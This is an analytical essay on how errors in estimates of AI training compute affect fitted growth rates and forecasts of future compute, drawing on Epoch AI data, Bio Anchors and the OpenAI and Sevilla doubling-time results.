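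The later list of 428 notable models since 2010 gives growth in training compute of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, though the text at the top of the page still gives 4.4x. The new central value is just outside the 2024 interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. These intervals cover the variation expected among samples of similar models, but not changes in which models Epoch AI includes or how it estimates their compute.

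### Real differences between models

Even with perfect measurements, the points would not fall on a line, because developers train models of very different sizes at the same time. In August 2023, researchers released PeptideBERT, a small biology model that took 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP to train. Four months later, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about a billion times as much. Both are in Epoch AI's list of notable models. Measurement error can explain only a small part of the gap between them.

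The bootstrap intervals reflect both kinds of scatter. The recorded figures already contain their measurement errors, so every new sample contains them too, along with the real differences. If the two are independent, their variances add:

total variance = variance of real differences + variance of measurement errors

In the 2024 analysis, the mean squared error around the line was 3.27 for notable models. If this is in squared orders of magnitude (OOM), which fits the spread of the listed figures, a typical model was 1.8 OOM from the line, or a factor of about 64. Tenfold measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.61 OOM. The table shows the slope formula's results with both values. For the shorter period, the calculation uses about 140 models, which is how many the later list contains from those months.

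| Period | Epoch AI's interval | Formula with tenfold errors only | Formula with scatter of 1.8 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x to 4.6x | 4.0x to 4.2x | 3.7x to 4.5x |
| February 2022 to May 2024 | 1.5x to 11.8x | 3.3x to 5.9x | 1.8x to 10.7x |

The formula comes close to Epoch AI's intervals once it includes the full scatter. Measurement error, with a σ of 0.61 OOM, accounts for only 0.37 of the total variance of 3.27, or 11%. If every developer published an exact figure, the scatter would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7 OOM, and the calculated interval for the shorter period would be 1.9x to 10.2x instead of 1.8x to 10.7x. Waiting another two years would improve the growth rate estimate for notable models far more than perfect data on the models already released.

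Frontier models are much closer together, so measurement error can be a larger share of their scatter. The table shows how much perfect measurement would narrow the interval for the growth rate, for different sizes of present error.

| Models, 2010 to May 2024 | Scatter around the line | Narrower by, if errors are now within 10x | Narrower by, if errors are now within 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1.8 OOM | 6% | 1% |
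| Frontier models | 0.86 OOM | 29% | 6% |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 0.73 OOM | 45% | 8% |

These percentages assume that the errors are independent and that 90% of them are within the stated factor. They suggest that better estimates help most at the top of the range, where forecasters already look. Even there, perfect measurement would not halve the interval. The scatter in the last row also limits how large independent errors can be. If real frontier compute had followed the trend line exactly and all the scatter came from measurement, 90% of the estimates would still be within a factor of 16 of the true values.

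### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, similar in size throughout the record and unrelated to date. In the notes to its later fit, Epoch AI makes the related assumption that its estimates are unbiased. The slope is unbiased even if the average error isn't zero, as long as that average stays the same from year to year.

Errors are not independent when several models share one source of error. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, is listed at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and so are U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, two later versions built on it. If the PaLM figure is wrong, all three are wrong by about the same factor, so they count as roughly one model for averaging out errors. If the 100 models in the ten-year example came in groups of five, each with a shared error, their errors would average out only as well as those of 20 independent models. The range of fitted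 growth rates would widen from 4.2x–4.9x to about 3.8x–5.4x. In an analysis of 63 frontier models released since 2018, Epoch AI dropped models that were fine-tuned from another model, which removes most duplicates of this kind. Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x a year, with 80% of the bootstrap slopes between 3.7x and 4.6x.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI multiplied chip speed, number of chips and training time for models with the necessary details, and fitted a line to the product. The product grew 4.3x a year, very close to the 4.2x from the recorded compute figures. This is a check on those estimates, but not an independent one, because many of the recorded figures come from the same hardware details.

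Shared errors also appear in research on training costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern as Epoch AI's 2023 cost study. Using cloud rental prices instead of hardware purchase prices roughly doubled the costs but raised their annual growth only from 2.4x to 2.5x. Both methods multiply a price by the same chip-hours, so the similar growth rates are not evidence that the chip-hours are accurate.

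Leaving out models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, raised the growth rate from the purchase method to about 3x a year. Nvidia's chips have market prices, but Google's cost of making TPUs had to be guessed. An error in that guess would affect many of Google's models at once, so it would not average out like an independent error. It is also possible that Google's costs did grow more slowly, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

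Errors of unequal size don't bias the slope, but they make it less certain, especially if the largest errors are near the ends of the record. This is a realistic concern because developers now disclose less about their newest models. Suppose that in the ten-year example, nine in ten estimates are within a factor of three for the first eight years, but only within a factor of 31 for the last two. The fitted growth rates again range from about 4.2x to 4.9x, so larger errors in the last fifth of the models widen the range as much as tenfold errors in every model. A forecaster can recover some of the lost precision by giving the uncertain estimates less weight in the fit.

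A few errors may also be far larger than a bell curve would predict. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed AlphaGo Zero using about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or around 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's later list gives 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less. The later figure may exclude the simulated games that produced the training data, which Epoch AI says took most of the compute. A difference this large matters in a small sample. When Epoch AI included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master in its 2024 fit, the recent growth rate for frontier models fell from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

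Finally, the formula treats the true trend as a straight line. The interval around a long-run average can be narrow even if the growth rate changed within the period. Training compute for frontier models, for example, grew 5.3x a year from 2010 but only 4.2x a year from 2018. The interval also doesn't account for any drift in the average error over time, and this drift biases the slope however many models the record contains.

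## Errors in the starting point compared with errors in the growth rate

An error in a trend line's starting point or growth rate changes the date at which the line reaches a given amount of compute. An error in the starting point moves every such date by the same number of years, while an error in the growth rate moves distant dates much more than near ones.

### How far a starting-point error moves a date

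Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the largest training run will reach a level C*. On the line log10 C(t) = a + b × t, the date is

t* = (log10 C* − a) / b

If every estimate is too high by a factor k, the fitted height a is too high by log10 k, while the slope b stays the same. The forecast date is then too early by

date shift in years = log10 k / b

C* does not appear in this formula, so the shift is the same whether the level is two years away or twenty. The table shows the shift for errors of 3x, 10x and 31x, the widths of Epoch AI's three confidence grades.

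| Growth per year | 3x error | 10x error | 31x error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 4x | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 2x | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.5x (doubling every 21 months, as before 2010) | 2.8 years | 5.9 years | 8.8 years |

The same error costs more years at a lower growth rate, so the tolerance for errors shrinks if growth slows.

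The delay caused by an error in the starting point depends on the growth rate near the end of the forecast. Suppose compute grows 4.5x a year for most of the way to C* but only 1.5x a year by the time it gets close. If the starting estimate was ten times too high, compute will still be a factor of ten below C* on the forecast date. Closing that gap at the slower rate takes 5.7 years, compared with 1.5 years at the faster rate.

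An error in C* has the same effect. If a forecaster guesses that some capability needs 10^30 FLOP and it actually needs 10^31, the forecast date is too early by 1/b years. But if the target is a multiple of a model in the same data, such as a hundred times GPT-4, an error shared by all the estimates cancels out.

### How a growth-rate error compounds

Two forecasts that start from the same point but use different yearly growth factors, g1 and g2, differ after n years by a factor of

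(g1 / g2)^n

Growth rates of 4x and 5x a year are both reasonable summaries of recent years. Forecasts using these two rates differ by a factor of 3 after five years and a factor of 9 after ten. Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier language models is 4x to 6x a year, and forecasts using the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 58 after ten years.

Larger disagreements about the growth rate matter much sooner. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, and Sevilla and colleagues later found one close to 5.7 months. Forecasts that use 3.4 and 5.7 months differ tenfold after 2.3 years.

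The error in the date also grows with the distance to the target. If compute grows by b orders of magnitude per year, it takes G/b years to grow by G orders of magnitude, so a given error in b changes the date in proportion to G.

| Distance to the target | Time at 4x a year | Time at 5x a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 OOM | 6.6 years | 5.7 years | 0.9 years |
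| 7 OOM | 11.6 years | 10.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 12 OOM | 19.9 years | 17.2 years | 2.8 years |

For a target two or four orders of magnitude away, a tenfold error in the starting point affects the forecast more than the choice between growth rates of 4x and 5x. The two effects are about equal at six or seven orders of magnitude, and beyond that the growth rate matters more.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

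Epoch AI tested its growth rates in 2024 by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and came out in late May 2020. At 4x a year, the largest model should have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. At 5x a year, the figures are 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, are between the two projections.

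This is a weak test, because the 4x to 5x range came from data that included both models. Epoch AI also fitted lines using only models released before GPT-3. These showed compute growing 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had a much wider range to choose from.

The same calculation can be extended to Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, 5.1 years after GPT-3. In the table, the 4x and 5x projections for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch AI's rounded figures, and the other entries were calculated with the same method.

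| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (est. 2 × 10^25) | Gemini Ultra (est. 5 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (est. 5 × 10^26) | Error for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models before GPT-3) | 8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4x too low |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.4x too low |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2x too high |
| 6.9x (frontier models before GPT-3) | 7 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^27 | 11x too high |
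| 11.5x (OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time) | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 7.9 × 10^28 | over 150x too high |

In 2020, a careful forecaster might have used the 6.9x rate for the largest models. The rate's 90% interval was only 5.9x to 8.0x, yet projecting from it overestimates Grok 4's compute by more than a factor of ten. Compute grew by about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, well outside that interval. The 6.9x rate may have been accurate for earlier growth, but growth then slowed.

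OpenAI's growth rate, which relied on a few exceptional systems, already projected about 14 times too much compute for GPT-4. No plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate would make that rate correct. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, training compute has grown between 3.5x and 5.3x a year since GPT-3. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, the range is 2.7x to 6.7x. OpenAI's rate also projects 7.9 × 10^28 FLOP for Grok 4, a training run that would have cost about $110 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

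When a forecast starts from a single model, any error in that model's estimate carries over in full to every projection. GPT-3 is a good choice in this respect, since Epoch AI's rounded 3 × 10^23 FLOP is only about 17% below the 3.6 × 10^23 that Heim quotes. GPT-4 would be riskier because its estimate is graded "Speculative". A fitted line avoids most of this problem by averaging over many models, but the latest models may be above or below the line.

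### The Bio Anchors forecast

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on transformative AI, provides a much longer-range test. It forecasts when the compute a developer can afford will reach the amount required.

Cotra estimated the requirement by weighting and combining several guesses based on biology, called "biological anchors". Most start from the computing capacity of the human brain and differ in how far ahead an AI system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another counts the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the requirement about twelve orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 needed.

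For the affordable compute, *Transformative AI and Compute* lists her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms:

- The compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, then levels off after six orders of magnitude of progress by 2100.

- Spending on the largest training run can rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. At the time, the most expensive run in a published paper had cost about $1 million.

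- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit of between one and five orders of magnitude.

The product of the three is called effective compute, because it counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model with the same three quantities and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. As Open Philanthropy explains in its account of that model, the growth rates of quantities that multiply together add up:

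growth of effective compute = growth in software + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in spending

When growth is measured in orders of magnitude a year, the forecast is the distance to the target divided by the sum of the three growth rates. Three modest errors in the same direction therefore add up to a large one, which compounds every year.

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Alexander thinks that is about twenty years too late, though he thinks most of her premises have held up well. She was close on spending and the price of compute, and progress since 2020 has come largely from larger training runs, as she expected. She left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error. Her main error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The later estimate is 200% a year, which is a yearly factor of 3.0 instead of 1.3.

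Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source for the rate was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she expected progress on narrow tasks to be faster than progress towards transformative AI.

By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and it actually grew 10.7x. The effect on a distance of twelve orders of magnitude is large:

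| Yearly growth of effective compute | OOM per year | Years to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x (expected) | 0.56 | 22 |
| 8.3x (expected, with only the algorithmic rate corrected) | 0.92 | 13 |
| 10.7x (later estimate) | 1.03 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes about nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. Errors in measured training compute matter much less. If the figure for GPT-3 were ten times too high, the date would move by 1.8 years at 3.6x a year, or by one year at 10.7x. Alexander similarly argues that the differences between the anchors matter little over such a distance. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

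### Checking the growth figures

The comparison between 3.6x and 10.7x comes from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, in which John Crox used Epoch AI's newer data. The 3.6x figure is easy to misread because Alexander's essay uses it both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for Epoch AI's estimate of physical compute alone. The Epoch AI figure combines with a factor of 3.0 for algorithms to give 10.7x.

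Crox's own summary gives growth of about 2.5x a year for the original settings of Davidson's model and about 12x for the updated data. When growth is slow, a small disagreement about the rate has a large effect on the forecast date. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6x a year but 30 at 2.5x. The difference is small at the higher rates, with the same growth taking 12 years at 10.7x and 11 at 12x.

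Cotra's own median date of 2053 fits the slower rate better, since it implies growth of twelve orders of magnitude in 33 years, or an average of 2.3x a year. The 3.6x figure may still describe the early years fairly well, because all three of her curves flatten later. Dividing the distance by one constant rate only approximates her model.

Crox's recalculation also makes it less clear that the growth assumptions caused the error. According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model brings its date for artificial general intelligence forward to 2030. But Crox changed two inputs. He used faster growth, which alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also judged that AI systems of 2024 could already automate a few percent of AI research tasks, so he lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.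 This change alone moved the date to 2032.

Growth therefore accounted for only about half of the revision. The rest came from lowering the required compute by 3.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5,000. An error in the required compute affects the forecast like an error in the starting point. At growth of 2.5x a year, the lower requirement should bring the date forward by 9 years, close to the 8 years in Davidson's model. A large enough error of this kind can matter as much as an error in growth, but errors in training compute estimates are usually far smaller than a factor of 5,000. The new requirement is also uncertain, since it depends on a judgement about how much research AI systems could automate in 2024.

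Nobody can yet say how far off Cotra's date for transformative AI was. Alexander compares it only with current opinion, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Researchers can check the growth rates against data, but the twelve orders of magnitude remain a guess.

### Treating the growth rate as uncertain

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Bio Anchors before most of the newer data existed. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did and thought her model was overconfident. Alexander quotes him as saying that its main rates were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

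Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had taken 3.6x a year as the central estimate but allowed for anything from 2x to 7x. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would then take between 14 and 40 years, with a central estimate of 22, giving dates from 2034 to 2060. Slow growth delays the date more than fast growth brings it forward because the rate is in the denominator. This range would still have excluded 10.7x a year, but it would have put much more weight on the 2030s. According to Alexander, Cotra's published model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast.

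Hobbhahn's version of the model gave a median date of about 2036. He assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, with slightly slower hardware progress, and he lowered the amount of compute an AI system would need relative to the human brain. Because he changed both growth and the requirement, his result does not separate their effects. He used single numbers for the rates in the calculation and widened his personal range of dates by judgement.

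His words "change over time" point to a further problem, which is that even a forecaster who knows the past growth rate exactly has to decide whether it will continue.

### Whether growth can continue to 2030

If training compute grows from Grok 4's level at 4x to 5x a year, the largest run at the start of 2030 will take between 2.6 × 10^29 and 7 × 10^29 FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether such runs would be technically feasible and concluded that about 2 × 10^29 FLOP probably would be by the end of the decade. It estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

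| Constraint in 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 30 |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 100 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 50 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,300 |
| Delays in passing data between calculations | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 33 |

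Every range is wider than a factor of ten, and the range for data is wider than a factor of 1,000. Better estimates of past training runs would do little to narrow these ranges, because the ranges depend on future power stations, chip factories and sources of data. They also cover only what is feasible. Epoch AI notes that runs of this size would require developers to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

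A tenfold measurement error would matter a great deal in one part of this analysis, the estimate of the power needed in 2030. Epoch AI based that estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips with a power demand of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. If the Llama compute figure were ten times too high, each megawatt would deliver a tenth as much compute as Epoch AI assumed, and the run would need about 60 gigawatts, which is above even the top of the range for training across several sites. Llama is a sensible starting point because Meta published the details needed to estimate its compute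 closely.

By 2025, Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow, mainly because larger projects take longer to build. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about six months. A new data center takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they fund the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

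In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that value was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accumulating delays reduce average growth to about 1.5x a year and move the date to about 2035. The argument applies to a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training compute could still grow 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share. It also acknowledged that the effect of the delays might be only half as large. Some data centers are built quickly, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days.

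Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects the supply of chips directly. He expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027 and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, which together would make that company's compute grow 3.4x a year. The share cannot keep growing at that pace, because a company with 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 would have all of it about four years later. Dean also expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow growth in chip output after 2027, from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x.

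He forecasts even slower growth for training compute than for the company's total compute. He expects the leading company to spend a growing share of its compute on research and generating data. He predicts that compute for training runs in 2027 will be more than 20 times its 2024 level, which is growth of at least 2.7x a year and well below the recent trend. The projection depends partly on a scenario in which AI systems automate much of AI research, so it is not a neutral forecast of what developers will do.

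### Comparing measurement error with doubt about the trend

The table below starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and follows four possible paths. The third extends Dean's minimum rate for training beyond 2027. The fourth assumes two more years of growth at 5x a year, then 2x a year. The 2x rate is roughly what results if the value of the compute grows 1.5x a year, as in Epoch AI's example, and the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, as in Dean's projection.

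| Growth after July 2025 | Reaches 10^29 FLOP | Reaches 10^31 FLOP | Delay if Grok 4's figure is 3x too high | Delay if it is 10x too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | late 2028 | late 2031 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 4x a year | spring 2029 | late 2032 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.7x a year | late 2030 | mid-2035 | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 5x for two years, then 2x | mid-2030 | early 2037 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |

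The growth paths reach 10^29 FLOP about two years apart. A tenfold error in the Grok 4 figure would matter about as much as the choice of path, so better measurement would be useful here. A threefold error would matter less, but still noticeably. The paths reach 10^31 FLOP more than five years apart, while the delays from measurement error stay the same, so uncertainty about future growth matters more than even a tenfold error.

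An error in the starting point also shifts a forecast by more time when growth is slower. On the last path, a threefold error shifts the forecast by about as much time as a tenfold error does when compute grows 4x a year. A forecaster who expects growth to slow therefore needs more accurate estimates of current models than one who expects it to continue at the same rate.

A tenfold error in the starting point changes forecasts of how many models will pass a given compute level by less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI extrapolated recent trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, which is growth of about 1.9x a year. If all the estimates were off by a factor of ten, the trend would shift by about a year and a half. The 2030 count would then change by a factor of roughly 2.6, from 200 to about 80 or 500.

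## Errors that change over time, and the choice of which models to count

An error shared by all the estimates leaves the growth rate alone only while it stays the same size. Suppose the average error, in OOM, starts at e0 and changes by d every year. The forecaster then fits a line to

log10 C_measured(t) = (a + e0) + (b + d) × t

The starting error e0 moves the line up or down, but the yearly change d adds to its slope. The slope error doesn't depend on the number of models, so even a database of a thousand models with this fault gives the wrong growth rate with a narrow interval around it.

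If the bias moves by one OOM over five years, d is 0.2 OOM a year, a factor of 1.58. True growth of 4.5x a year would then be estimated as 7.1x if the bias moves upward, or 2.8x if it moves downward. This can happen without any single estimate being off by more than tenfold, since the bias could run from 3.2x too low to 3.2x too high.

| Total change in the bias | Over two years | Over five years | Over ten years |
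|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.2x or 6.4x | 3.9x or 5.2x | 4.2x or 4.8x |
| 3x | 2.6x or 7.8x | 3.6x or 5.6x | 4.0x or 5.0x |
| 10x | 1.4x or 14x | 2.8x or 7.1x | 3.6x or 5.7x |

The bias can also change suddenly, for instance when a new training method arrives. If models are spread evenly over a record of T years and the bias jumps by s OOM after a fraction p of it, the estimated slope is off by 6p(1 − p) × s/T OOM per year. A jump halfway through causes one and a half times the slope error of a steady drift of the same total size. If every estimate in the last two years is too low by a factor of three, true growth of 4.5x per year appears as 3.3x in a five-year record and 4.0x in a ten-year one.

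### What could make the errors drift

As developers disclose less about their models, compute estimates mainly become noisier. For Sora Turbo, an OpenAI video model, Epoch AI could only give a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Such estimates bias the trend only if they are mostly too high or mostly too low.

Compute estimates could be biased upward if estimators infer the compute of secret models from benchmark scores. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, roughly the later estimate in the Bio Anchors comparison. An estimator whose reference models are a year out of date will then overestimate compute by a factor of about three, and one whose models are two years out of date by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI's limits on its reference group are meant to prevent this.

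Missing models have the opposite effect, because leaving out a large unpublished run lowers only the recent end of the record. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason why the largest models in their dataset seemed to grow more slowly, along with a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters and limited budgets.

Lower-precision arithmetic affects only estimates based on chips and time. Epoch AI notes that models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers. Developers later moved to 16-bit formats, and some now use 8-bit ones. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 chip in 16-bit formats and 1.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit, and assumes 16-bit unless the developer says otherwise. If a developer switches to 8-bit without saying so, the estimate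 would be about 1.5 times too low at the same utilization. That error is small, but the average error across models would grow as more developers did this.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious candidate. In this stage of post-training, a model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. If post-training compute kept growing at the estimated pace of tenfold every four months, it would catch up with pre-training compute in eight months. During that time, counting only pre-training would give a growth rate of 1.6x a year, while the true total would be growing at 4.5x a year.

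Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this pace could hardly continue for much more than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar view from OpenAI's benchmark data, in which it typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time. Developers could make such large increases only because they started from very little. Once post-training settles at a fixed share of total compute, leaving it out makes later estimates too low by a constant factor, which doesn't affect their slope.

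An estimate from chips and time can err in the opposite direction. It includes the hours spent on reinforcement learning but may overcount the operations in them, because chips spend much of this stage generating text, which uses less of their capacity. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. An estimator who assumes 40% utilization for hours that ran at 10% counts four times as many operations as the chips performed.

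The training compute of a model that learns from synthetic data depends on whether we count the compute used to train the model that wrote the data. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP learns from text written by a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, its training compute is either 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, before counting the compute used to generate the text. The table shows the effect of three of these omissions if each grew steadily over five years while the true total grew 4.5x a year.

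| Omission | Final estimate too low by | Fitted growth |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming 16-bit speeds while all developers move to 8-bit | 1.5x | 4.1x |
| Ignoring post-training while it rises from 1% to 100% of pre-training | 2x | 3.9x |
| Ignoring the training of a "teacher" model ten times larger, as all developers adopt one | 11x | 2.8x |

The first two together would lower the fitted rate to 3.6x. These figures are calculated from assumed changes, and nobody has measured the actual drift in the record. They suggest that ordinary mistakes about hardware matter less than disagreement over what belongs in the total.

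### Final training runs and total research compute

Accurate compute figures for final training runs can still mislead someone who wants to know how much compute goes into developing AI. Before a final run, developers test designs at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that final runs of released models took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its products.

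Denain and Wu found two more cases when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts before selling shares.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares of spending are uncertain. MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose compute Denain and Wu largely had to guess. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

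These figures cover one year per company, so they measure the size of the gap but not its growth. If final runs' share of total research compute halved over five years while the total grew 4.5x a year, compute for final runs would grow only 3.9x a year.

There is some evidence of such a shift at OpenAI. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion. Its research capacity also roughly tripled. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, while research took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and roughly half of compute in 2025. A chart of only OpenAI's flagship final runs would show a fall over much the same period.

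### Selecting models by noisy estimates

Frontier trends include models because their estimated compute is high, which favors models whose compute was overestimated. Suppose ten models all used the same compute and 90% of estimates are within tenfold of the true value, so that the standard deviation of the errors (σ) is 0.61 orders of magnitude (OOM). The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest estimate would on average be about 0.94 OOM too high, or nearly nine times the true value.

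| Number of equal models | Largest estimate, if errors are within 3x | Largest estimate, if errors are within 10x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2x too high | 5.1x too high |
| 10 | 2.8x too high | 8.6x too high |
| 20 | 3.5x too high | 14x too high |
| 100 | 5.3x too high | 33x too high |

If the size of the errors and the number of candidate models stay the same, the largest estimates are too high by a constant factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope changes if the errors or the number of candidates change. For example, if true compute grows 4.5x a year and the pool grows from 10 to 100 models over five years, with tenfold errors throughout, the largest estimates grow 5.9x a year. If the pool stays at 10 models but errors widen from threefold to tenfold over the same period, the largest estimates grow 5.6x a year. Falling disclosure could therefore make growth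 look faster than it is, even if the guesses about secret models were right on average.

The effect is weaker when models differ in size, as real ones do, because only a very large error can put a small model at the top. If true sizes and errors both follow bell curves, the expected excess is σ²/S times the same 1.54, where S is the total scatter of the estimates. Epoch AI's data show a scatter of 0.73 OOM for frontier models. At that scatter, the largest of ten estimates would be about 6x too high with tenfold errors and 1.5x too high with threefold errors. Better estimates of the few largest models remove most of the problem.

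The number of models near the frontier may also be fairly stable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but it expects only 6 to 35 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run at any time, with the median staying at 14 to 16. These are the models that an error could plausibly make look like the largest. Even if their number rose from 6 to 35 in five years, tenfold errors would make growth of 4.5x look like no more than about 5.7x.

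### The 3.4-month and 5.7-month doubling times

In the best-known dispute over compute growth, the choice of models and years mattered far more than measurement. OpenAI reported in 2018 that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (AI Impacts quotes an earlier version that gave 3.5). Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Compute grows 11.5x per year at OpenAI's rate and 4.3x at Sevilla's.

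Both teams estimated compute with the same methods. For measurement error to explain the gap, the error in OpenAI's figures would have had to change by a factor of nearly 200 between 2012 and the end of 2017. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three. It confirmed most of them with the researchers who had built the systems, according to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's chart and notes behind the claim.

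OpenAI's (2018) chart has 15 systems, from AlexNet to the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, with systems for image recognition, translation and other tasks in between. OpenAI picked results that were well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate their compute.

Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend using their own, larger dataset over the period OpenAI had covered. They also separated "large-scale" models, which used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, from the rest. The table gives doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets.

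| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (62) | 5.7 (93) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (24) | 4.2 (47) | 5.7 (72) |
| Large-scale (from late 2015) | 3.0 (7) | 8.7 (15) | 10.7 (19) |

Over the period OpenAI studied, 31 models give a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. This is close to OpenAI's result and uses twice as many models, so OpenAI's small sample does not explain why it found such fast growth.

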